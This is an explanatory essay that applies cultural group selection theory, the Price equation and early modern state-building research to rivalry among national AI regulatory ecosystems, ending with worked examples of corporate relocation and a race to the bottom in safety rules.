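# Competition among national AI ecosystems as cultural group selection

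## What cultural group selection is and how it applies to national AI ecosystems

Cultural group selection is the theory that a custom or institution can become more common because the groups that have it do better than other groups. Those groups may grow faster or attract newcomers, or their neighbours may copy them. Anthropologists and biologists developed the theory mainly to explain why humans cooperate on a large scale with unrelated people.

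The theory may also apply to competition over artificial intelligence. Governments in Washington, Beijing and Brussels regulate AI differently, and officials in each capital worry about falling behind. This rivalry may make particular kinds of AI law, safety norms and development strategies more common, whatever any one government intends. If it does, the favoured ones could be either more or less careful. Almost nobody has modelled AI blocs this way, so most of the evidence comes from research on other groups, such as herders, churches and business firms.

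The idea goes back to Charles Darwin, who argued in *The Descent of Man* that a tribe whose members readily helped one another would defeat most other tribes. Darwin did not distinguish genes from culture as we do now, but he thought that human groups differed little in inborn traits and greatly in custom. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues set out the modern theory and the evidence for it in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (2016).

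### What the theory requires

Cultural group selection occurs when a version of a socially learned trait becomes more or less common because groups that hold different versions differ in success. For this to happen, people must learn the trait from one another, by imitation or teaching, accurately enough that the group keeps it as members come and go. There must also be lasting differences in the trait between groups, and a group's success must depend on which version it holds.

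*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (Handley and Mathew, 2020) gives an example from livestock herding. Suppose one population forbids its members to steal animals from anybody who follows the same rule, while a neighbouring population forbids stealing only from relatives. Members of the second population lose more animals to one another. Over time that population declines because it grows more slowly, its members leave, or they adopt their neighbours' rule. A herder who switched rules alone would break the local norm and be worse off, so he has to move, or most of his neighbours have to change at the same time. Similarly, an AI company that would like to work under a trusted inspection regime cannot create one alone.

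A group's success must depend on the trait, a requirement that is easy to overlook. Suppose other governments copy American AI policy because American companies are ahead. If that lead comes from deep capital markets, the policy is spreading because of a success it did not produce. Rules can spread this way, but their spread is then not evidence of whether they help the countries that have them.

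### Three ways for a group's customs to spread

Richerson and colleagues distinguish three processes, and two neighbouring restaurants are enough to illustrate them.

In differential survival and growth, some groups expand or replace others. For example, if a restaurant with good kitchen routines opens new branches and one with bad routines closes, good routines become more common even if nobody at the failed restaurant learned anything. This process is slow among whole societies. Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) estimated rates of group extinction in Papua New Guinea, and Richerson and colleagues report that these rates imply a beneficial trait would need 500 to 1,000 years to reach most groups in a region.

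Selective imitation can work much faster. The struggling restaurant copies its rival's menu and booking system, and nobody has to go out of business. But copying depends on contact between the groups, and on people being able to tell what the successful group does differently.

In selective migration, cooks and waiters leave the badly run restaurant for the well-run one. Similarly, many migrants leave countries with a weak rule of law for countries where it is stronger. Departures also strengthen the other two processes, because they weaken the group left behind and may push its leaders to copy the practices of the group that is gaining members.

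The history of synthetic dyes shows how these processes can combine in a national technology industry. British companies founded the industry in the nineteenth century. German companies then lobbied their provincial governments to support research chemists in the universities. The German dye makers hired those chemists' students and set up the first industrial research laboratories, and by 1900 German companies dominated the world market. British and American governments, universities and companies began to copy German research institutions on a large scale only after the big research programmes of the Second World War had shown what such institutions could do. Public support for research spread first through competition between companies and decades later through deliberate copying, and Britain's survival as a state was never at risk.

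Richerson and colleagues extend the argument from companies to countries. They suggest, without measuring it, that national economic regulation may form a further level of selection above the firm, where governments and industries rise or fall through differences in success, learning and migration between countries.

### What keeps groups different

Each of these processes makes groups more alike by replacing one group's customs with another's. Unless something else kept groups different, selection would soon have no differences to act on. Richerson and colleagues list several forces that maintain these differences, and four of them matter most for regulation.

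People tend to copy what most people around them do, so newcomers usually take up local habits instead of diluting them. A group can therefore absorb a steady flow of migrants and stay culturally distinct. Genetic differences between groups have no comparable protection, because migrants pass on the genes they arrived with.

Coordination payoffs have a similar effect. Driving on the left is a good idea only where others do it. Once a country's companies, auditors and courts have built their work around one testing standard, anyone who uses a different standard gains little from it, even if it is better. Two countries in identical circumstances can therefore settle on different rules and keep them.

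Punishment can sustain almost any norm, useful or not, if it burdens punishers little and hurts those punished a lot. National AI rules therefore may not be adaptations, since a rule may last for decades only because a ministry fines people who break it.

Finally, some institutions are too complex to borrow. Outsiders rarely see all the parts working together, insiders often cannot explain them fully, and nobody can try out a legal system on a small scale first. Genoese merchants long relied on personal reputation to keep trade honest. When their growing businesses left them no time to keep track of reputations, they turned to a model close to home and chose a formal legal system based on Roman law, which the Church had preserved. AI law is likely to be hard to borrow for the same reasons. A legislature can translate a foreign statute in a few weeks, but acquiring the inspectors, technical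 staff and unwritten habits that make it work takes longer.

### How different the groups must be

A trait that harms individuals but helps their group is a harder case. An AI developer that spends months on safety tests may lose customers to a domestic rival that skips them, even if the whole country benefits from public trust in its AI products. Competition within the country works against careful developers, while competition between countries favors those with more careful developers. Whether careful development spreads depends on which effect is larger.

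The answer comes from the Price equation, a general way of accounting for selection at several levels at once. It states that the change in how common a trait is will be proportional to

V_g × β_g + V_w × β_w

V_g is the variation in the trait between groups, and V_w is the variation within them. β_g is the rise in a group's average success as the trait becomes more common in it. β_w is the effect of the trait on an individual's success compared with others in the same group. For a trait that is costly to individuals and good for the group, β_g is positive and β_w is negative, so the trait spreads only if the first product is larger than the second. Rearranging gives the condition that Richerson and colleagues print:

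group benefit / individual cost > (1 − F_ST) / F_ST

F_ST is the share of the trait's total variation that lies between groups, or V_g / (V_g + V_w), where V_g is the variance between groups and V_w is the variance within them. It is 0 when all groups have the same average and 1 when groups differ but the members within each group are identical.

If F_ST is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.99 / 0.01, so the benefit to the group must be more than 99 times the cost to the individual. At 0.1 the benefit must be more than 9 times the cost, and at 0.5 it only has to exceed the cost. The required ratio falls most steeply when F_ST is low, so even small differences between groups make selection far easier. Above 0.5 the ratio drops below 1, which is possible because "group benefit" means the rise in the group's average success after subtracting the cost to its members.

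In 2009, Bell, Richerson and McElreath used this condition to compare cultural differences between neighbouring countries with genetic ones. They estimated the cultural differences from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs. Khan's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* gives their version of the inequality, which differs only in notation, and calculates the ratios at the median values. The table shows these figures alongside later measurements. Except for Khan's two ratios, the values in the right-hand column come from the formula.

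| Groups and trait | F_ST | Benefit-to-cost ratio required | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent ethnic groups in a Congolese province, genes (highest value) | 0.002 | 499 | Handley and Mathew |
| Neighbouring countries, genes (median) | about 0.003 | 311.5 | Khan |
| Neighbouring countries, survey attitudes (median) | about 0.07 | 14.15 | Khan |
| Four ethnic groups in Kenya, social norms | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10.5 to 3.7 | Handley and Mathew |
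| The US or China against other countries, survey attitudes | 0.10 to 0.20 | 9 to 4 | Handley and Mathew |

Cultural differences between groups are ten or more times larger than genetic differences. In their own survey data, Richerson and colleagues found values from just above 0.01 for some traits to more than 0.6 for others. Handley and Mathew also cite differences of up to 0.12 within single countries, which is more than the difference between some pairs of countries, so national borders are not always the deepest divisions.

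These figures show that selection between groups could happen, and Handley and Mathew looked for signs that it had. They asked 759 people from the four Kenyan groups about 49 social norms, then presented 16 short stories in which a character could help or harm a stranger. People were less willing to endorse cooperation with members of culturally distant groups. A rise in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted chance that a person would endorse the cooperative act. The result fits the theory, but the data come from a single period and do not show norms spreading. Cultural distance also had a correlation of 0.93 with geographic distance, which makes their effects hard to separate. Handley and Mathew reply that norms about raiding followed geography least and predicted cooperation best. They also warn against freely applying findings about herders to modern states, where top-down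 formal regulation shapes both competition and cultural differences.

That warning matters for AI because law can change F_ST. The survey figures measure what populations believe and are weak evidence of what AI developers do. If a state enforces a testing requirement on every developer in its territory, hardly any variation remains within the state. F_ST for that practice then approaches 1 wherever other states have no such requirement, and the required ratio falls towards zero. By contrast, one laboratory may follow a voluntary safety norm while another in the same city does not, and both may sell in the same dozen countries. F_ST is then close to zero, and almost no group benefit would be large enough to favour the norm. Enforcement can therefore let selection between countries act strongly on a practice it would otherwise barely affect. Companies still bear the cost of complying, however,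 and can lobby against the rule, which moves the pressure within the country from the market into politics.

### Groups, traits and inheritance in AI

The group here is a national AI ecosystem, meaning a state together with the AI developers, computing power, skilled people, capital and rules under its jurisdiction. The European Union counts as one ecosystem where it makes the rules. These groups have more porous boundaries than herding societies do. A company can have its headquarters in one country, its data centres in another and its customers in fifty, so it is not obvious which ecosystem should get credit for its success.

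The trait can be a law, a safety norm or a development strategy, but it is not the AI model itself. A law might require developers to test a model before release, and a development strategy might involve heavy state investment in domestic chips. A safety norm is a shared expectation about testing, disclosure, safeguards or restraint, whether or not it is law. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also uses evolutionary language about states, but it treats them as the environments in which models evolve. In this account, different data rules, languages and strategic priorities produce models specialised for each jurisdiction, much as isolation produces new species on separate islands. This leaves open whether the jurisdictions' own rules are under selection.

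Rules pass from one generation of officials to the next because statutes stay in force until somebody amends them, civil servants train their successors, and companies teach new staff what the regulator expects. Rules also pass between countries, usually with changes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the vocabulary of India's data protection act, such as "purpose" and "consent", to the European template, although India did not always follow the European structure. The act is not an AI law, but such partial copying is what one would expect if regulation has lines of descent.

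### What counts as success

In biology, success means surviving offspring. States do not reproduce, so applying cultural group selection to them requires another measure of success. People who write about AI competition choose different measures, often without saying so.

The effect of a regulatory delay depends on what counts as success for a national AI ecosystem. Chinese regulators held back Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while they completed a mandatory security assessment, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). If success means a lead in AI capabilities, six months is a serious loss. If it means military power, the delay matters only as far as a consumer chatbot is relevant to weapons or intelligence work. If it means investment, the effect could go either way, because investors dislike both delays and products that a government may later ban. If it means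 public welfare, the effect depends on what the assessment found and what would have happened without it.

The measures also differ in whether all countries can improve at once. A lead is relative, so one country can gain it only if others lose it, but public welfare can rise everywhere, for example if every country becomes safer. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) observes that AI development often has winner-takes-most dynamics, in which success brings large relative advantages, but that it need not become an arms race if institutions and markets favour cooperation, for instance through shared safety benchmarks. Policy can therefore partly shape the form the competition takes.

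What gets selected depends on how success is measured. If the measure is power, selection favours whatever rules produce power, and careful testing survives only if it adds to power or barely reduces it. The same testing may be what spreads if success is measured by public welfare.

Each process of selection has its own measure of success, so analysts cannot simply choose the one they prefer. Conquest and coercion favor military strength. Migration favors places that offer what migrants want, and a company choosing a location may care more about energy prices, taxes and legal risk than about the safety of the people who live there. Imitation favors what the imitating government admires and can see. Investment totals and model rankings are public and constantly reported, but an accident that was avoided leaves no trace. A country could therefore serve its citizens very well and still lose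 companies and have no imitators.

Rules can also spread for reasons unrelated to the success of the countries that use them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes European, Chinese and Indian approaches to data and digital infrastructure as competing products, and predicts that developing economies will choose among them more by what they cost to adopt than by the quality of the rights they offer. A cheap and simple rule may then spread even if the country that invented it has done no better than others. That would be cultural evolution but not group selection. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether governments copy the rules of countries that are doing well or the rules that are easiest to copy.

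### The proposal to model regulatory blocs as islands

The most direct application of the theory to AI blocs is a single paragraph in *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), which presents a mathematical game between users, AI developers and regulators. In discussing the game's limitations, the paper proposes, as a next step, modelling each regulatory bloc as an island, with its own network of users, developers and regulators and loose connections to the other islands. The islands would compete through cultural group selection, for which the paper cites Richerson and colleagues among others. Developers might move to regimes that suit them better, and regulators might imitate the regimes of more successful groups.

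Those two examples are selective migration and selective imitation. The paragraph does not mention islands that grow or disappear, which seems reasonable for modern states over the few years in which AI policy changes. Such a model would depend heavily on how loosely the islands are connected. A good rule could never spread beyond the island where it began if nothing moved between them. But if developers and ideas moved freely, the islands would soon be alike and selection would have no differences to act on.

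The proposal does not define what makes a group "more successful", so a modeller would have to. One option is the regulators' payoff in the existing game, where they earn funding when people adopt AI and incur a cost when they enforce rules. By that measure, the most successful regime would have wide adoption and low enforcement costs, whether or not its AI was safe. Scoring islands by their users' welfare could give a very different result from the same equations.

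Nobody appears to have modelled group selection among national AI ecosystems yet. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) has language models play the three roles in the original game. Each game has one regulator, one developer and one user, so no blocs compete, and the paper lists competition between regulators and group selection as future work. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) combines the Price equation with a game in which institutional rules shape how agents behave, and the rules survive or fail according to the results for the organisations that use them. This applies multi-level selection to AI governance, but the competing units are organisations, not states.

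Without a formal model, the debate about AI rivalry rests on four views. One is that rivalry between states rewards power over safety, as war once rewarded states that could raise armies and taxes. A second is that companies matter most, because they can leave strict jurisdictions for lenient ones and so weaken rules everywhere. A third, more hopeful view is that governments watch one another and copy the rules that work, so good regulation spreads. The fourth, held by sceptics, is that states are too few, too long-lived and too deliberate for selection to explain much about their AI policies.

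## The view that rivalry between states rewards power over safety

People who hold this view argue that governments fear falling behind in AI because a rival with a large lead might be able to attack or coerce their countries, and no higher authority exists to stop it. A government must therefore consider both how well a safety rule protects the public and whether it slows the country's own developers while the rival's carry on. Governments that ignore the second question fall behind until they change their rules or no longer have influence. Safety rules could weaken in this way even if no government wanted careless AI.

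Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, gave the argument a general form in 2015 and called it military-economic adaptationism. It was part of his defense of a modest technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes society in ways people do not fully choose. In his account, communities can refuse a technology, but if it makes the countries that adopt it much richer or stronger, a society that refuses it comes under pressure to change its mind and may lose its independence if it does not. The same pressure applies to the institutions needed to exploit the technology. A country studied over a few years may seem to choose freely, though a comparison of many countries over centuries may show that competition left few options open. Applied to AI, the argument implies that a country can reject fast development only for a while, unless its rivals reject it too.

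The evidence for such long-run pressure comes mostly from Europe between about 1500 and 1800. No government then had to regulate anything like AI, so at most the process that produced the pressure could apply to AI.

### How war built the state

Bellicist theory holds that war and preparation for war built the modern state. Its best-known slogan comes from the American sociologist Charles Tilly: "War made the state, and the state made war." He described one mechanism within states and another between them.

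Inside the state, the pressure came from the cost of fighting. A medieval king had few officials and bad roads, so he left the defence of much of his realm to local lords and let them draw on the people there in return. From the fifteenth century war became far more expensive. Cannon could bring down old castle walls within hours, so engineers designed massive new fortifications, and rulers began to train and pay soldiers all year round. Tilly, quoted on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, wrote that the people who held the men, weapons and money were reluctant to give them up without strong pressure or compensation. Rulers therefore bypassed the lords and taxed their subjects directly. To do that they had to find out who lived where and what each household owned, and employ permanent officials to collect the money and account for it. This administration grew out of rulers' efforts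 to win wars, and Tilly stressed in a working paper that they had no intention of creating national states.

As war became more expensive, the states with the most people and money gained an advantage. They took territory from the losers, and its taxes and recruits helped them win the next war. The losers shrank, became easier targets and sometimes disappeared. Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 independent political units in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918.

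Conquest could spread a state's institutions. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, give the example of Silesia, a rich province that Prussia took from Austria in 1740. The Prussians replaced tax farmers, private contractors who collected taxes for a profit, with salaried officials. They also suppressed the assembly that represented local interests. Annual tax collection more than doubled. Prussian administration spread because Prussia won a war, a pure case of differential survival and growth. Institutions also spread by selective imitation. Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, note that Prussia learned from Sweden how to finance war out of conquered land, and that Peter the Great westernised the Russian army after fighting the Swedes.

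### Did war make European states larger?

Tilly supported the claim about conquest with rough counts of states. Two later studies tested the claim with largely the same map data and reached opposite conclusions.

Abramson (2016), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, traced the borders of European states from 1100 to 1790 and found that the typical state became smaller and that small states survived better. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th.

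Abramson argues that before mass conscription, states could use money to hire an army as well as equip one. Venice in the fifteenth century had 60 per cent more revenue than France, and a rich city could pay a mercenary captain and his men for a campaign season. A small state with trade and towns could therefore survive. Towns might also have grown because small states governed them well. To tell cause from effect, Abramson used random variation in climate. Some areas had better temperatures for growing wheat, so they could feed more people and develop towns. Abramson assumes that these temperatures affected borders only through the growth of towns. The areas that gained towns for this reason had more and smaller states.

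Cederman and colleagues matched Abramson's border data, which record changes every five years, with 346 interstate wars between 1490 and 1790. They counted a gain as war-related if one state took land from another during or just after a war in which the two fought on opposite sides. To measure the overall result, they squared each state's share of Europe's land and added up the squares. The total, which they call territorial concentration, is the chance that two randomly chosen places belong to the same state. It rose from 0.09 to 0.23, which is roughly equivalent to going from eleven states of equal size to four.

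They also found that larger states gained land from smaller ones much faster in wartime than in peacetime. States that had won territory by war went on to win more, the snowball effect that Tilly described. Among the great powers, Prussia and Russia grew mainly by war. The Habsburgs gained much of their early territory through marriage and later conquered a great deal more from the Ottomans. France is a weaker case, since after 1490 it gained slightly more land peacefully than by war.

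The table shows that the same borders look different depending on the measure. Abramson calculated the two sizes, and Cederman and colleagues calculated the other two figures.

| Measure | Earlier value | Value in 1790 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of a state | 33,000 km² (1400) | 71,000 km² |
| Size of the median state | about 15,000 km² (1100) | about 290 km² |
| Number of states | 263 (1490) | 215 |
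| Territorial concentration | 0.09 (1490) | 0.23 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how each study weights states. Abramson gives every state equal weight, so the Holy Roman Empire's many tiny, self-governing cities, abbeys and principalities keep the typical size small no matter how much land Russia or Austria gains. Cederman and colleagues weight states by territory, so the great powers dominate their measure.

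Abramson also counted states that died in war together with states that died in peacetime. Cederman and colleagues confirm that large states died more often overall. But when they separated the two groups, they found that small states died far more often than large ones during wars, and that the opposite was true in peacetime, when states could end through royal marriage. They also say that 1100 is too early a starting point for a theory about gunpowder armies, although Abramson found that size and survival were related in much the same way in every period.

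Both studies can be right, because most European states stayed small while a few large ones came to rule a growing share of the land. War caused much of that expansion. Cederman and colleagues do not think conquest caused all of it, and they find little support for a drastic "Darwinian" process of elimination. They also accept that war and expansion caused each other, and no statistical method is likely to separate the two effects for the process as a whole.

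The same choice of measure arises with AI. If rivalry makes careless development normal in the United States and China but nowhere else, counting countries would show little change, but weighting them by computing power would show that most of the world's advanced AI had come under weaker rules. The weighted count seems more useful for judging the danger from AI.

Cederman and colleagues show that warlike states gained territory, but not that any particular tax system or type of ministry made them win. Cultural group selection requires that link between an institution and victory, because territorial growth alone does not show that an institution spread. Gennaioli and Voth come closer to providing the link.

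### When the threat of war builds a state and when it does not

War was common in many places that did not build strong states, including medieval Europe and pre-colonial Bali. To explain why only some places at war built them, Gennaioli and Voth model two rulers who each decide how far to centralise their tax systems. Centralising brings in more revenue later, but the ruler must first buy off or defeat local power holders, which costs more in a divided country than in a cohesive one. If war breaks out, the winner takes the loser's tax revenue.

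If money has little effect on who wins a war, a poor ruler has nearly as good a chance as a rich one, and a full treasury mainly makes its owner a tempting target. In that case, rulers facing the threat of war do less to build their states than they would have done in peace, the reverse of what Tilly's slogan "war made the state" suggests.

If money decides wars, a ruler with a full treasury will probably win, so cohesive states invest heavily. In a divided state, centralising is so difficult and victory so unlikely that the ruler does better to give up. The gap between the two kinds of state widens until the weak ones lose out. The remaining powers then all build up their capacity to tax and fight, which Gennaioli and Voth call a "race to the top".

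Data from 374 battles show that financial resources became more important for victory as military technology changed. Tax systems diverged over the same period. Tax per person, relative to urban wages, rose tenfold in England between 1500 and the late eighteenth century, while it fell slightly in the Ottoman Empire. Poland's total revenue was half of England's in 1500 and 5 per cent of England's in 1780. Polish reforms failed because the assembly of nobles had to agree unanimously, and Poland's neighbours eventually divided the country among themselves.

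Under Gennaioli and Voth's model, rivalry need not push every country in the same direction. If a country's rank in AI depends as heavily on spending as victory in battle came to depend on taxes, a few states will compete hard and many others will drop out. A country that has given up on leading gains little by sacrificing safety for speed. The pressure to loosen safety rules should therefore be strongest in the United States and China, and weaker in countries that mostly buy AI from abroad. But the model is about kings and tax revenue, and nobody has tested whether it describes spending on AI.

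### Selection without conquest

Poland's fate is a poor guide to what happens to states that fall behind today. When Cederman and colleagues extended their measure of territorial concentration to the present, they found that it stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century and briefly reached about 0.37 during the Second World War. It was 0.26 during the Cold War and fell to 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Europe had not been so fragmented since the early seventeenth century. Cederman and colleagues mention norms against conquest, demands for self-determination and the divisive effect of nationalism as possible reasons, and also point to Russia's difficulty in taking territory in Ukraine. They conclude that Tilly's theory does not extend easily to the present. Some scholars go further and argue that a modern state's survival depends more on legitimacy than on strength.

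Defenders of the view can reply that the threat of harm is enough. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, studied how quickly countries took up 20 major technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, between 1820 and 2008. New technology threatens established businesses, which press governments to block it by restricting imports, granting monopolies or setting prohibitive safety standards. In Milner and Solstad's model, a government weighs this lobbying against the danger of facing a foreign challenge with outdated technology. That danger is greater when many states have similar strength than when a few hold most of the power.

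To test this, Milner and Solstad measured how unevenly the world's population, heavy industry, energy use and military resources were distributed among states each year. When power was one standard deviation less concentrated, countries increased their use of new technologies by about 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.3 per cent. They also describe how growing international competition led Swedish policymakers to back the country's first railways.

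Their finding supports Dafoe's claim that rivalry limits what a society can refuse, but it has weaknesses as evidence about AI safety. The index of concentration has one value a year for the whole world, so the more than 80,000 observations of technology use share only 188 values of it. Anything else that changed worldwide in the same decades could explain part of the pattern. The study also measured how fast countries adopted technology but not what happened to their safety standards, and a government can build railways quickly while still inspecting the bridges. Finally, Milner and Solstad warn that their theory may fit cutting-edge technology less well because leading states can restrict access to it, and they give chipmaking machines as an example.

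If AI capability is concentrated in a few countries, the rivalry may also put less pressure on most other countries than people fear. The United States and China lead by a wide margin, and a contest between two dominant powers should worry other governments less than a contest among many equals.

Another reply is that states compete for rank even when their survival is secure. Rendall (2022), in *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection*, points out that Norway, Niger and North Korea all survive with very different policies. Becoming and remaining a great power is much harder, and great powers do the most to shape international politics. Rendall therefore defines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations. States that become and remain great powers tend to have beliefs and institutions that make them act as if they sought influence, whatever their leaders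 intend.

Sweden and Prussia illustrate the difference. Sweden dropped out of great-power competition and enjoyed three centuries of relative calm. Prussia kept competing and became the core of a powerful Germany, which twice tried to dominate Europe and was then partitioned. Sweden's path was better for anyone who wanted a quiet life, but Prussia had far more effect on how other states behaved. Rendall argues that a practice matters if the leading states have it, even when few states do, just as giant chains like Walmart define the retail market even though corner shops outnumber their branches.

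Rendall adds that selection also operates inside states. Leaders have to win and keep office, and most citizens care more about security than about their country's rank, so democracies tend to select more cautious leaders than international competition alone would favour. Rendall suggests that bolder rivals need not overtake them, and compares democracies with firms that their workers own and manage. Such firms give more weight to keeping jobs than to profit, and perhaps more to workplace safety, yet they often last for decades alongside conventional competitors, probably because their workers are more productive. Similarly, Western democracies competed less hard than the Soviet Union during the Cold War but had a larger economy behind them. By this reasoning, a democracy with a strong enough economy could afford a costly AI safety rule if its voters wanted one.

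Rendall supports the argument with analogy and historical examples but offers no systematic test. The result also depends on the period considered. Extreme nationalism gave Germany and Japan more influence in the 1930s and then led both to disaster, so a trait that raises a country's influence for a decade may ruin the country within two decades. Anyone who applies the theory to AI should name the favoured traits in advance, because otherwise any policy of a leading power could be presented as a cause of its lead.

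### What rivalry should favour in AI

Zhenyu Wang applies Tilly's argument to AI in an article in Zhang, Hu and Galligan's *Technology and Governance in the Age of Web 3.0* (2025), an edited issue of a political science journal. Wang drops the claim that war made the state but keeps the broader claim that lasting outside pressure, whether military, economic or technological, leads governments to expand what the state can do. In Wang's account, a country's leaders come to see AI as a contest between nations, then build up the state's ability to raise money, collect data, direct companies, provide research facilities and training, and gather information about the technology.

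Wang compared the United States, France, Brazil and Singapore, using official statements since 2017, national AI strategies and newly created institutions. All four governments had expanded these abilities, and those whose leaders saw sharper rivalry had done more. The United States did the most, issuing nine orders, plans and acts on AI at ministerial level or above in 2023 alone. In France, an official report warned in 2018 that the country could become a "data colony" of the United States and China, and by 2025 President Macron was promising investments of €109 billion.

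Wang chose four countries that had all strengthened the state's role in AI, so the comparison cannot show what happens where leaders see no rivalry. Official statements are also doubtful evidence of motive, because a minister who wants money for an AI programme has good reason to talk about a race. Above all, the study shows that governments responded to competition, but not that those with the favoured policies did better than others or that anybody copied them for that reason, and selection requires one or the other.

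Within those limits, the history suggests that rivalry should favour command of computing power. This is the closest parallel to the tax revenue of early modern kings, since both are sources of strength that only a large or rich state can assemble. The United States has tried to increase its own supply and limit China's. Between 2022 and 2024 it tightened export controls on advanced chips, and in 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX launched Stargate, a $500 billion project to build AI infrastructure. Macron called the French plan "France's Stargate", which is a kind of imitation, although the American project was too new for anyone to know whether it would succeed.

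Rivalry should also favour close ties between the state and AI developers. To understand AI, Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, studied how armed forces adopted electricity. Both are general-purpose technologies, with uses throughout the economy. Ding and Dafoe argue that an army cannot develop such a technology in its own arsenals and has to draw on civilian talent, industry and infrastructure, where most of the progress happens. A government that wants military strength from AI therefore needs good relations with the companies that build it. Early modern rulers similarly needed merchants and bankers, and Tilly noted that they promoted the fortunes of those who could help them borrow and buy. In a modern example from Wang, Macron himself telephoned Nvidia's chief executive when the French developer Mistral AI wanted a partnership with the American chipmaker.

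These ties could weaken safety rules even if no one decides to weaken them. A ministry that depends on two or three companies for its military systems will hesitate to fine them or delay their products. But a government that is a developer's largest customer can also insist on tests that the developer would refuse to an ordinary regulator.

Rivalry between states may favour speed in adopting AI more than speed in releasing new models. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the rise and fall of great powers depends more on how new technologies spread than on which country introduced them first. If he is right, delaying a new model's release by a few months does a country little harm. Rivalry would favour countries whose factories, hospitals and offices use AI widely, and would put pressure on a safety rule mainly if the rule slowed that use.

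Tilly's account also gives a reason to expect rivalry to increase administration. The states that won were those that could count, tax and organise their people. A government that wants power from AI likewise needs to know what a model can do, who owns the chips and whether a foreign agent has tampered with a system. France set up a national institute for AI evaluation and security in 2025, while it was trying to catch up with the leaders in AI. American export controls depend on officials who can tell which chips matter and trace where they go. People with these skills could also enforce a safety law, which a state would struggle to do without them.

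A government may still use this capacity for other ends. According to Gennaioli and Voth, European states regularly spent 80 per cent or more of their budgets on the military, so the new tax offices did little at first for the welfare of taxpayers. But they also argue that rulers who were building a state had more reason to accept limits on their power, because better institutions reduced resistance at home. Governments could have a similar reason to accept limits if they need public consent to build data centres or use citizens' records for AI.

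Bellicist theory therefore predicts that some AI safety rules will survive. Rules that protect models from theft, or that make military systems reliable, add to a country's power and should spread. Rules that mainly protect consumers, foreigners or future generations should last only where they impose little burden, where voters insist on them, or where the country has stopped competing for the lead. How many rules fall into each group depends on whether safety rules reduce a country's strength at all, which we cannot learn from these historical studies. The prediction would be weakened if a leading AI power kept a burdensome rule through years of sharp rivalry and held its rank.

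Recent policy gives the view some support. In their introduction to the journal issue, Zhang and colleagues report that the United States, the European Union and China framed the problems of automated decision-making quite differently, but that their regulation began to converge after 2024 as it softened to favour innovation. They attribute this partly to competitive pressure. That pressure may come from fear of a rival state's power, as bellicist theory holds, or equally from fear that developers and investors will move to a country with lighter rules. The softening alone is not enough to tell which fear had more influence.

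## The view that companies' freedom to move pushes AI rules down

A government with no military rival and no interest in its rank among the great powers may still fear that developers and investors will leave, because it wants the jobs, taxes and expertise that an AI industry brings. If companies can move to a country with lighter rules, other governments may loosen their own rules to keep them. United Nations University's *AI Governance Arbitrage* makes a version of this argument, that a patchwork of laws, technical standards and company policies encourages regulatory arbitrage, which means placing an activity in the jurisdiction whose rules suit it best.

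This is selective migration of companies, capital, researchers and training runs (the long computing jobs that produce AI models). As these gather in countries with lenient rules, more of the world's AI work takes place under those rules, even if no government changes a law.

### Relocating, computing abroad, withholding and threatening

A company that relocates takes its headquarters, and perhaps its staff, to another country. The country it leaves loses tax revenue and skilled people as well as control over the company.

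A company can also stay where it is and do its computing abroad, by building a data centre in another country or renting space in one. Only the training run moves, and the company can bring the finished model back as a file.

A company that withholds a product from a market with strict rules does not relocate any of its operations. The rules stay in force, and residents avoid the product's risks but lose its benefits.

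Finally, a company can threaten to do any of these things. Threats are easy to make, and a government may loosen a rule because it believes one, even when no company planned to leave. Companies' complaints about a law therefore don't show that they move.

### When moving pays

An invented example shows what the decision to relocate depends on. Northland's testing rules cost an AI company €10 million a year, and Southland's would cost it €4 million. Moving would cost €25 million once, including new offices and the loss of staff who refuse to go. The company plans five years ahead and, to keep the sum simple, ignores interest. It moves if

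(annual compliance cost in Northland − annual compliance cost in Southland) × years > cost of moving

Moving would save the company €30 million and cost it €25 million, so it moves. If moving cost €40 million, it would stay. At a moving cost of €25 million, Northland can keep rules that cost the company up to €5 million a year more than Southland's without losing it. If moving becomes cheaper, that difference has to be smaller for the company to stay.

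The example assumes that the company escapes Northland's rules by leaving. If Northland applies them to everything sold there, the company saves nothing unless it also gives up its customers in Northland.

Compliance costs may be too small to make many companies move. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that bringing some AI systems into line with the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000, or add up to 17 per cent to development costs. A €400,000 bill might ruin a start-up, but a developer that spends billions on computing would not move its headquarters to avoid it. Such a developer has more to fear from delays, restrictions on data and fines, which under the Act can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue.

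### How two governments can end up with rules that neither wants

In a race to the bottom, jurisdictions successively loosen their rules because they fear losing activity to one another. Suppose Northland and Southland each have half of the AI industry and both start with strict testing. Half the industry is worth 5 points to a country, and strict testing is worth 3 points in harm avoided. If only one country loosens its rules, the whole industry moves there. The table gives Northland's points first.

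| | Southland strict | Southland loose |
|---|---|---|
| Northland strict | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| Northland loose | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

Loosening its rules raises Northland's score from 8 to 10 if Southland stays strict, and from 3 to 5 if Southland loosens too. Southland faces the same choice, so both loosen. Neither gains any industry and both lose the benefit of testing, so each ends up with 5 points instead of the 8 it would have had if both had stayed strict.

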